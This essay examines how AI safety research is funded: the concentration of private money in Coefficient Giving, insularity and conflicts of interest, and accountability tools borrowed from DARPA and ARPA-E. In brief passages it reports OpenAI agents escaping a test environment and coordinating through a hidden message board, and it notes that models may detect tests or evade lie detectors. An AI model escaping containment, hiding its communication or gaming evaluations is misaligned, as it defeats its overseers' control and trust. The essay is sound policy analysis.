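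Schemes such as golden tickets and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process can rescue divisive proposals because no critic has a veto. This is good when the worst outcome is wasted money, but bad when a critic objects that the research would help somebody build a more dangerous model. Funders could let a single enthusiast back a project when only money is at risk, and ask for wider agreement when the research might be dangerous.

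For that to work, a funder who rejects a project as harmful has to tell the other funders why. Otherwise the applicant can go to another funder, who will have only the applicant's account of the project.

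## The risk of insularity and capture by a small network

Comparing opinions protects funders from making the same mistake only if they formed those opinions independently. In AI safety, one funder provides most of the private money, and many of the grantmakers, grantees and advisers have worked together.

A field is insular when its members mostly hire, cite and consult one another, so outside objections arrive late or not at all. Its funding is concentrated when a few funders supply most of the money. A funder is captured when its decisions come to serve a particular group's interests instead of the funder's purpose.

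Concentration, insularity and capture can each occur without the others. NIH pays for a large share of American academic medical research, but its reviewers come from universities across the country, so the money is concentrated without the field being insular. Ten equally rich donors who all consulted the same three friends would be insular without being concentrated. An official at one small agency among dozens might tilt an open competition toward a firm he hopes to join, which is capture even though money is plentiful elsewhere and anyone can apply. IPTO was both dominant and insular, but when most of its grantees didn't want a computer network, Roberts overruled them, so they hadn't captured him on that decision at least.

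### How concentrated the money is

According to rough public estimates from summer 2026, eight private funders gave about $554 million to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million, or 72 percent. For 2026, the estimates total about $1.78 billion from nine funders, with Coefficient Giving expected to supply $1 billion, or 56 percent.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the squares. The score is 1 for a field with a single funder and 0.1 for a field with ten equal funders. AI safety scored about 0.54 in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving's 72% share contributed 0.52, and would score about 0.38 in 2026. The threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US government's 2023 merger guidelines is 0.18.

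| Estimate | Coefficient Giving's share | Sum of squared shares | Number of equal funders with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, using Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million | 70% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 2026, expected | 56% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 65% | 0.48 | 2.1 |

The figures are rough because the estimates count some money twice and some totals include other causes. About two-thirds of the expected fall in concentration comes from the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is a guess. The estimates also leave out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, so they don't cover researchers employed at Google DeepMind, for example.

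A more serious problem is that the score counts who provides the money, not who decides where it goes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that in 2025 it directed over $200 million, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funding partner. It also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff. Lightcone Commons, which is new in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others, so it adds a new way of choosing grants without adding many new donors.

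Concentration could also rise again. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. If one of them came to dominate AI safety funding, the field would depend on a funder with a direct stake in an AI company.

### One large funder or two

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, said in July 2026 that he would rather see two Coefficient Givings of the present size in 2027 than one twice as big.

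Lewars thinks the number of funders matters less than whether someone else could become a group's main backer if its biggest funder left. Resolution would do badly on this test, since it has only one funder and few others could replace an award of up to $160 million. One program officer's uncertain judgment can practically decide whether a group survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Even if the funder asks for nothing, a group that plans this way gives up some of the freedom that its light grant terms were meant to provide.

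Lewars also argues that the biggest funder's blind spots become the whole field's, because smaller donors tend to follow its assessments. He thinks several able people will hedge against each other's mistakes better in separate organizations than in one office. He doubts that one organization can be good at both $100,000 seed grants and $100 million awards, or that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. At that pace, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, would reach about $2.8 billion between them, far less than the $37 billion a year that AI wealth might produce.

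Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a global health fund. Both could gain if donors spread their money around, and he tells readers to discount his advice accordingly.

The best argument for a single large funder is that it already has the staff. If only 30 to 60 people in the world do this kind of grantmaking, as Hazell guessed, a second Coefficient Giving would have to hire many of them away from the first. The field might end up with two understaffed funders that hold the same opinions. Lewars suggests recruiting from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs, but they are better qualified to judge a malaria program than an interpretability lab. New foundations would probably make worse grants for a while. Two funders might also both give a large grant to the same group, and having more funders raises the chance that an overoptimistic one will back something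 harmful. Lewars answers that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders, who could consult one another, whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

The shortage of grantmakers can make a field more insular. Coefficient Giving's staff write that they have moved toward looking for people to fill gaps in the field, which takes much more staff time per dollar than handling applications. They closed an open call to make the change. Headhunting may well find better founders, but closing the call removed one way for unknown researchers to seek funding.

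Coefficient Giving agrees with much of Lewars's case. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it conceded that it and Good Ventures made up a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked others to correct its blind spots. It also described a case in which another funder had covered for it. It had been slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety work more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that work.

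It also claimed that it can usually find opportunities for outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes in AI safety. Good Ventures turns down some good proposals, including some from conservative policy groups. Many grantees also don't want a single source to supply most of their budget, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept another from Good Ventures. But that second dollar would otherwise have gone to another grant, so a donor who counts all of it as a gain overestimates the benefit.

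If new donors take all their advice from Coefficient Giving, the money will come from more sources, but the same people's judgment will still guide where it goes. Coefficient Giving points donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise independently.

### The FTX collapse

In 2022 the field briefly had another very large funder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave money through the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) credits the fund's grants with strengthening the communities around AI risk and widening their influence. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund dissolved less than a year after its launch. Some nonprofits never received grants they had been promised, and others faced demands to return money.

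FTX's Future Fund was the second large funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy had been funding the field for years and was still there after FTX collapsed. People usually cite the collapse as a warning against depending on one funder, as does Lewars, who notes how much damage it did although FTX supplied only a small part of the money. It supports that warning in part, since the field didn't lose all its funding at once, but it also shows that a new funder can be the one that fails. A second funder protects a group only if the group takes money from both or could quickly switch.

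A collapse in AI share prices would be a different kind of failure, in which grantees would lose future gifts but keep past ones. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that donations from Anthropic's staff wouldn't be clawed back even if the AI industry collapsed, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

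A funder can also leave without any scandal. Warren Buffett committed most of his giving to the Gates Foundation in 2006, but has since left it out of his estate plans and, in July 2026, out of his midyear gifts. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to *Good Ventures Foundation*, ProPublica's summary of its tax filings. That is a large reserve, but its donors could still change their minds about AI safety.

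### Whether the money steers research

Grant data alone can't show whether a dominant funder is paying for what researchers already want to do or changing what they want to do. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's technical grants by topic and concluded that most of the money went to "meta" work and very little to making AI systems aligned, controllable or safely built. The analysis took a few hours and relied mostly on the names of grants. It is also out of date, since the awards to Redwood and Resolution pay for the work it found little funding for. Its conclusion does fit Coefficient Giving's admission that it was slow on technical research.

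*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used keywords to sort the papers and their authors into safety, ethics (work on present harms such as biased systems) and mixed groups. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-author ties were between people in the same group.

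Roytburg and Miller also report that cross-field links depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and that figure fell to zero after the top 100 authors were removed. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figures were 53 percent and zero, so most of the fragility comes from the structure of co-author networks. There is stronger evidence that the two fields are separate, since 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could be connected within five co-author steps, against 21.5 percent with random labels. Even so, 51 percent of the authors had a mixed record, and the study left out preprints, which is how many safety researchers publish.

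In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to rate how much each of 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. But a paper got the lowest mark if it never mentioned the other field, and most technical papers wouldn't. They also doubt that the safety and ethics communities should merge, because separate groups can pursue different lines of inquiry without diluting them.

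Neither study recorded who paid for the papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) did, for about 49,800 AI papers, and found that industry-funded work is growing more insular, citing relatively little that industry didn't fund. That may partly reflect which laboratories have the largest models. Comparing what safety papers that acknowledge Coefficient Giving cite with what similar papers with other backers cite would be a much better test of its influence.

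Funders can also steer researchers before anyone applies. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which reports the views of experts, argues that researchers infer from a call's wording which methods the funder values. A computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a careful study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands, so a call that mentions only technical topics discourages the people who most need the money. The paper names OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and Britain's Alignment Project as examples. The Alignment Project did fund economists, though, so its call didn't deter everyone outside computer science.

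Critics mention interpretability more than any other topic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one branch of it "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability themselves, joked in 2024 that students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza. Google DeepMind's decision to cut back on sparse autoencoders suggests that poor results can lead researchers away from a fashionable method, at least in a company that pays its own researchers. An independent group whose funder still likes the topic has more reason to continue despite poor results.

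### People who move between funders and grantees

Several people have recently crossed between the organizations that give money, receive it and argue about how to give it.

- Members of the team that ran Britain's Alignment Project, including Geoffrey Irving, founded Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds.
- Caleb Watney, whose proposal at the Institute for Progress led toward NSF's X-Labs, now leads Coefficient Giving's AI policy work in Washington.
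- Joe Carlsmith led the Open Philanthropy team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially about AI. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as he explains in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.
- Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI and disease.

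These are ordinary career moves in a field with few experienced people, and none of them is evidence of a bad grant or misconduct. They can also spread useful knowledge. Irving's group, for example, had just read hundreds of alignment proposals when it began planning its own organization.

The overlaps reduce the number of independent opinions an applicant can get. Resolution has a small budget for grants to other researchers, so someone whose proposal the Alignment Project rejected may find some of the same people judging it again, this time with Coefficient Giving's money. Outside experts reviewed the Alignment Project's proposals, which makes this less of a problem than if Irving's team had chosen alone.

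Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its staff are close to the people they fund. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to list family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might be involved in a grant, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to respond, for example by telling the approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. In an earlier version, the *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy defended allowing grants involving such relationships because excluding them would mean passing over some of its best opportunities.

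Li found the same tradeoff between knowledge and bias at NIH, but each reviewer there was only one member of a panel. A Coefficient Giving investigator usually needs just one colleague's agreement. The disclosures also stay inside the organization, so outsiders can't check whether grants to friends turn out as well as other grants.

### Ties to AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct tie to an AI company. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company and get a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). A 1 percent fall in that stake's value would cost the foundation about $1 billion, roughly four times what it might give to AI safety this year. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the team responsible for that giving. But a nonprofit that controls a company has reasons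 besides money to want it to be safe, and the foundation may well fund research that embarrasses OpenAI. Outsiders will be able to judge this once it has a record of grants.

Anthropic's founders and staff will be in a similar position once they can give away their shares. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has said the company's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but a group that depends on gifts from Anthropic's staff has an indirect financial interest. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, said that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

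Grantees have taken different approaches to money from AI companies and people connected to them. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026, several other groups, including FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no published policy on donations from AI company employees.

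Coefficient Giving is linked to Anthropic through its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, whose early stake in the company now belongs to a nonprofit. They can't spend it on themselves, but a higher share price would leave more to give away. Coefficient Giving wrote in July 2026 that much of the future funding it expects depends on the value of extremely volatile assets. Funders counted separately in the concentration score could therefore all have to cut back at the same time.

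Redwood's role in the Hugging Face investigation shows how funding ties can complicate outside scrutiny. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood relies on grants from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in OpenAI's chief rival. OpenAI brought Redwood in anyway, so it evidently didn't consider this disqualifying. But if the report had been much harsher or milder, someone would have attributed that to Redwood's funding.

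Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rejects the idea that it serves one company. "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He added that Coefficient Giving doesn't have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation.

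### Critics outside the network

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her organization. This would be capture if it were true, but a refusal is weak evidence for it. A funder with no connection to Anthropic might also refuse because it thinks that street protests don't work or that a pause is a bad idea. A donor's investments also don't settle what the donor will fund. Tallinn is probably heavily invested in AI, yet his fund's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI systems, and it gave over $1.5 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Transformer groups with PauseAI as unlikely to attract Anthropic money.

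Academic critics are more concerned about standards of evidence. A 2025 paper compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language studies of the 1970s, whose researchers saw more language in their animals than was there. The critics noted that most claims of scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They took the risk seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

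The field's defenders say that it became a separate community because universities wouldn't accept it. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Working with acquaintances is also faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, said that with a stranger he first has to find out who they are. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The community has also become less closed, with applications to MATS, its best-known training program, rising about twentyfold in three years.

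The network has also been right about some important things. Berger says that events now look like what his colleagues predicted many years ago, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 coordinated through a hidden message board. This is strong evidence against dismissing the fear of misbehaving AI as groupthink, but much weaker evidence that the network has picked the best ways to prevent that misbehavior, which is the judgment funders rely on.

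*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) builds on Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document their work openly enough for outsiders to challenge it. Outsiders who want to do that full time still need funding. Transformer, which has published some of the most detailed criticism of the network, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving deserves credit for funding a critic, but this means that even criticism of the network partly depends on the same donors.

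## Ways to hold program managers to account without removing their discretion

Outside critics can object to a funder's grants, but only the funder can give someone the power to check its program managers. It can require a director or panel to approve a grant beforehand, and require the grantee to reach milestones during the work. Afterward, it can publish its reasons for the grant, have outsiders evaluate the results, or dismiss the manager.

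Checks before a funding decision reduce a program manager's discretion the most. If a panel votes on who gets the money, a manager who sees something the panel missed can't act on it. Requiring a single approver is much less restrictive, because the manager has only one person to persuade. Milestones barely restrict the manager. They limit the grantee and give the manager more power, since the manager judges whether the work has met them. Checks after the fact leave every decision with the manager, but a manager who expects to be blamed for each failure will soon pick only safe projects.

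Early checks hindered DARPA's staff in the 1980s, when competition law made it riskier to work out a program with researchers in advance. According to Gilliam, program manager Paul Losleben had twice his earlier budget but thought he was accomplishing less. Ronald Ohlander, whose budget rose from $14 million to $55 million, thought the extra money more than made up for the paperwork. McKenzie, who had worked on the ARPANET at BBN, wanted the government to move back toward "accountability for the results, rather than accountability for the pennies".

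Results are a noisy way to judge a manager. Suppose a good manager's projects each have a 10 percent chance of success and a mediocre manager's have 5 percent. After 20 projects, the good manager has a 12 percent chance of no successes, and the mediocre one has a 36 percent chance. A funder that dismissed everyone with no successes would have to wait years for the results, and would then lose about one good manager in eight and keep nearly two-thirds of the mediocre ones.

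The exception is research that might be dangerous, which needs a hard check beforehand because a later evaluation can't undo the harm.

### Heilmeier's questions and the single signature

The lightest check before a program starts is to have the manager write down what it is for. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* sets out eight questions for every proposed program. The answers below are for a hypothetical AI safety program.

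| What the manager must explain | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| The goal, without jargon | Detect when an AI model is lying |
| Present methods and their limits | Testers question the model and read its written reasoning, which it could fake |
| What is new, and why it should work | A detector that reads the model's internal activity, which has worked on small models |
| Who cares | Companies and governments deciding whether a model is safe to release |
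| The risks | The detector may fail on stronger models, or developers may train models to evade it |
| The cost | $40 million |
| The time | Three years |
| The midterm and final exams | Midterm: catch lies in models that another team trained to lie. Final: do the same on a model released after the detector was finished |

The Heilmeier Catechism, DARPA's list of questions for proposed programs, doesn't give anyone a veto. It has the manager commit in writing to a test of success, so a later director can see whether the program passed or the manager changed the test. It also favors work whose success can be tested. The evidence for it is mostly that people keep using it, and DARPA's best-known success, the ARPANET, came before it.

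ARPA-H, the American health agency, has a longer version of the Heilmeier Catechism, which the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024) reproduces. The added questions include one about equal access to the results and one about how people might misperceive or misuse the program. The second would suit AI safety well.

The next level of control is to require a second official's signature. At DARPA, the manager weighs the reviewers' evaluations and recommends proposals on his or her own judgment. A second official, usually the head of the office, then checks that the choices fit the agency's mission and that the review followed the rules. DARPA bars that official from acting as a reviewer on the same call, so the signature is a separate opinion.

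Requiring approval for grants protects the funder only if approvers sometimes refuse. Several former ARPA-E program directors told the National Academies that the worst thing that could happen to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. ARPA-E encourages staff to attack one another's ideas openly, a practice it took from Intel. Coefficient Giving also relies on one approver for most grants, and it could show that approval is a real check by publishing how often approvers refuse.

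### Fixed terms and separate budgets

DARPA and ARPA-E managers usually leave after three to five years, which brings in new ideas and stops one person's favorites from becoming permanent. This turnover does less to make managers answer for results. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) points out that an ARPA-E director can spend up to 18 months of a three-year term designing a program, and the projects then run for about three years. The director has usually left before anyone knows how the projects turned out, and success or failure may not affect their next job. Managers are mainly held to account informally, by other researchers who remember who ran a good program.

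Fixed terms would cause more problems in AI safety, where perhaps 30 to 60 people make grants for a living. A funder that dismissed a third of its grantmakers every year would struggle to replace them. The funder could instead rotate them between subjects, so that a researcher who had relied on one grantmaker for three years would have to convince another.

A funder can also divide the money among several managers who don't need one another's consent. In 2018 DARPA had about 100 program managers and a $3 billion annual budget, or roughly $30 million per manager. Manifund's regrantors work this way on a small scale, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process does it with software. An applicant whom one manager turns down can try the next, and the funder can compare the managers' records. The comparison needs many grants, because 20 projects are weak evidence about one manager. If the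 money is divided too finely, managers also won't have the kind of budget Roberts wanted at IPTO, one big enough to attract somebody first-rate.

### Recusal and the DARPA director's slides

Short terms bring in people who have just left a university or company and will soon go back to one, which can create conflicts of interest. DARPA's main protection is recusal. A manager with a conflict steps aside and hands the proposal to a stand-in, and the two can't discuss it during the review. A professor on loan from Stanford, for example, can't review Stanford's proposals or later supervise its team. If an office head has the conflict, the stand-in normally has to come from another office, because a deputy would be ruling on the boss's interests.

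The best-documented failure involved Regina Dugan, who directed DARPA from July 2009 to March 2012. She had previously founded RedXDefense, a bomb-detection company that DARPA had funded since 2005. As director she disqualified herself from matters involving the company. In 2011 the press reported that the company owed her $250,000, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, asked for an investigation. POGO added in *Pentagon Watchdog Should Investigate DARPA Conflicts* (2011) that the last audit of DARPA's contracting it could find was from 1997.

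The investigators found that Dugan had used material from a RedX sales presentation, including its copyrighted diagrams and slogan, to brief senior military officials. She had removed almost every mention of the products, but her deputy still received an email asking for a copy of "the Red-X briefing", and a general who ran the Pentagon's work against roadside bombs told his staff to look again at what the company had once offered them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* concluded that she had used her position to endorse the company, violating rules that forbid even implied endorsements. It didn't substantiate the other allegations.

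Dugan disagreed, saying she had consulted an ethics adviser, followed the advice exactly and never made an explicit endorsement. The investigators replied that she hadn't told the adviser about the slides. RedX received $1.75 million in DARPA contracts during her term, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Pentagon Geek Caught in Shady Deal*, but the investigators found no evidence that her briefings had brought the company new revenue.

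Recusal covered decisions about the company, but not the idea it sold. Similarly, an AI safety grantmaker who steps aside from a friend's application could still tell other funders that the friend's approach is the most promising in the field.

While the inquiries were under way, DARPA wrote and updated six sets of ethics procedures, on topics such as orientation, exit interviews and jobs after leaving. A separate audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Ethics Program Met Federal Government Standards* (2013), sampled 40 of 204 senior staff and found 53 filings about possible conflicts, 30 of them recusals for financial interests. The auditors also rejected a complaint that former employees of the defense company BAE Systems had steered contracts to it. The only change to the rules themselves came earlier, in April 2010, and loosened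 them. Staff on loan, who had previously stayed out of all work involving their home institution, now had to avoid only matters that affected it, such as its proposals.

Another audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Improvements Needed at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (September 2013), looked at 36 DARPA contracts worth $426 million. It found that staff hadn't fully followed the review or contracting rules for 35 of them. For 28, the written evaluations or the manager's summary didn't properly support the choice. The audit identified no contract that DARPA shouldn't have awarded, and DARPA agreed to new guidance and training. But a manager's decisions are hard to review later if nobody wrote down the reasons.

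Nobody penalized Dugan. The inspector general made no recommendation because Dugan had left the government, and published the findings 15 months after finishing them, according to Government Executive's *Former DARPA Chief Broke Ethics Rules, Watchdog Finds* (2014). In *DOD Inspector General Report on Ex-DARPA Director Highlights Weak Ethical Oversight*, POGO's general counsel, Amey, called for stronger laws. Faster inquiries would also help, because when an agency's staff leave after a few years, investigations will often finish too late for anyone to be disciplined.

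### Stop-or-continue reviews

DARPA has used stop-or-continue reviews heavily in some periods and lightly in others. According to Fuchs, directors Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tether in the 2000s insisted on exams and milestones, while the directors of the 1960s and 1990s put more weight on finding the best people. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half.

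NSF decides whether to fund an X-Labs team's main work after giving the team 9 to 12 months to prepare. A team can ask to renegotiate its milestones if the technology changes.

Milestones can also free a grantee from other controls. In the Department of Energy's program for private fusion companies, each company proposes its own milestones and a price for each. The department pays the agreed price once it has verified the result, and in return it doesn't ask for itemized budgets or apply the usual federal cost-accounting rules. Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian (2026), in *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program*, describe how they and their colleagues at the department set up the program. The program is close to what McKenzie wanted, but it relies on companies that have private investors and can cover more than half the cost. A nonprofit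 AI safety group usually can't work for months before it gets paid.

The best evidence on such reviews again comes from ARPA-E. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that program staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff cut back produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. Staff may have correctly spotted weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have done damage, since a team that loses funding halfway through has less to show than one that planned for a small budget.

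Whether a review saves money depends on how well reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose a manager has 20 projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and each project costs $3 million in stage one and $12 million in stage two. Funding all 20 through both stages costs $300 million and produces two successes on average, or $150 million per success.

If a review after stage one passes 80 percent of the future successes and 30 percent of the failures, an average of 1.6 future successes and 5.4 failures go on to stage two. Stage one still costs $60 million, and stage two costs $84 million for those seven projects. The total is $144 million, or $90 million per success.

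| Review after stage one | Future successes passed | Failures passed | Total cost | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $300 million | 2 | $150 million |
| Good | 80% | 30% | $144 million | 1.6 | $90 million |
| Weak | 40% | 30% | $134.4 million | 0.8 | $168 million |
| No better than chance | 30% | 30% | $132 million | 0.6 | $220 million |

The weak review does slightly better than chance but is still worse than no review, because the funder has already paid for stage one of the future successes it cancels. If 30 percent of failures get through, reviewers have to recognize at least 45 percent of future successes for the review to be worth having. Checkpoints help only where reviewers can predict success more than slightly better than chance.

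Even a good review can be a mistake for a funder with plenty of money and few good projects. The good review in the example saves $156 million and loses 0.4 of a success, or $390 million per success lost. If a success is worth more than that and the funder has no better use for the money, it should fund all 20 projects to the end. The example also assumes that researchers propose the same projects with or without a review, but a team that faces a review in a year will tend to choose work that looks good by then.

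### Which milestones work for AI safety

Azoulay and colleagues think ARPA's methods need a measurable goal. ARPA-E's program on grid storage, for example, sought designs that could reach $100 per kilowatt-hour, which the industry then adopted as a benchmark. The researchers doubt that the methods suit NIH's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. AI safety has both kinds of problem. Blocking a specified set of attacks is similar to the storage target, while understanding how models reason is closer to understanding the brain.

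The most informative milestones are tests the grantee doesn't control, such as a machine check of a proof, a red team's attack or a second laboratory's attempt to reproduce a result. For proofs, the funder has to agree to the theorem in advance, since a team that picks its own can pick an easy one. One team can also train a model to hide a goal, and the funder can ask another team that hasn't seen the model to find the goal.

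Teams can game scores on public benchmarks by tuning their methods to the test. They can also game counts of papers or of suspicious features found inside a model. Other milestones, like the hiring condition on Resolution's last $52 million, are hard to game but provide little information about the research. A team can also pass a test without cheating or making anything safer, because a model may recognize the test and behave well.

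Long theoretical work often has no good early milestone. Hughes investigators looked no better than similar scientists for about three years, so ending their funding based on results at that point would have been close to the bottom row of the table. A funder of such work should probably give the whole grant at the start and judge the group when it applies again. Early milestones can still be useful if missing one leads to a conversation instead of an automatic funding cut.

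Removing the reviews may also weaken the manager's other powers. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that discretion in choosing projects works best with active supervision, since managers can more safely take a risk on a strange proposal if they can stop it later. They say nobody has tested this. If they are right, a funder that copies the old ARPA's trust in grantees must choose them better than DARPA does today.

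### What funders let outsiders see

Evaluating a manager's whole portfolio takes away little discretion, because managers aren't punished for any single failure, but it requires data. ARPA-E is one of the few agencies of its kind that publish the intellectual property their projects produce, according to *People, Places & Things* (2026), and it gave the National Academies' consultants anonymized records of how projects had performed against their milestones. As far as Azoulay and colleagues knew in 2018, Roland and Shiman were the only academic researchers DARPA had let into its archives. Much of the evidence about program managers therefore comes from ARPA-E, which is smaller and younger than DARPA.

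Public funders generally have to disclose more than private ones, but some private funders volunteer things that public ones don't.

| Funder | What it publishes | What outsiders can demand |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Calls, selection criteria and most award amounts | Records under freedom of information law, with exceptions |
| ARIA | Each program's thesis and a list of funded projects | No direct right to its records |
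| Coefficient Giving | Recipients and amounts for many grants, usually with a short description | Tax filings of the foundations that pay |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Amounts, split by group of recommenders | Very little |
| Manifund | Amounts, with regrantors' own explanations | Its tax filings |
| A donor giving through an ordinary company | Whatever the donor chooses | Almost nothing |

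Manifund comes closest to publishing the real reasons for grants, because its regrantors explain them on public project pages where others can comment. This is harder for large grants that rest on what former colleagues said about an applicant, because those colleagues would stop talking if their remarks became public. A funder could publish its reasons for backing the idea and show its notes on people only to an outside evaluator. It could also have each manager record an estimate of the project's chance of success when making a grant, so the evaluator can later check whether projects rated at 30 percent succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

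Few funders publish the proposals they reject, so evaluators can't follow up on those proposals. Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E had the same limitation.

### Funders with no voters or customers

The strongest objection to private funding is that the funder answers to nobody, and disclosure doesn't change that. Congress can cut DARPA's budget if it dislikes the agency's work, and customers can stop buying a company's product. When a private foundation spends $1 billion on the wrong AI safety research, nobody outside can stop it, and the researchers best placed to complain are hoping for grants from it.

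A private funder's staff answer to its donors, who can dismiss them or stop giving, but that is only one or two people, who may share the staff's mistakes. A better defense of private funding is that voters are poor judges of research and politicians can be worse. Under the present political review of US grants, an agency can lose interest in a sound project because an appointee's priorities changed. Private donors paid for work on AI alignment for years when most academics thought it was fringe, and a funder that needed public approval might not have done so.

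Some donors would add that the money is their own. This is only partly true in the United States, where a donor who takes a tax deduction passes some of the cost to other taxpayers. The results also affect people who never agreed to the grant, as when a bad safety test gives false assurance about a model.

Competition between funders would put some pressure on program managers, since a researcher whom one funder treats badly could go to another. That works poorly while one funder, Coefficient Giving, provides more than half of the private money. Until that changes, Coefficient Giving could give outside evaluators its files on a few hundred grants, as ARPA-E did. It could also include the proposals it turned down and agree beforehand to publish whatever the evaluators find. Some of the evaluators would have to come from outside AI safety, because Coefficient Giving already funds so many of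 the people who know the field.
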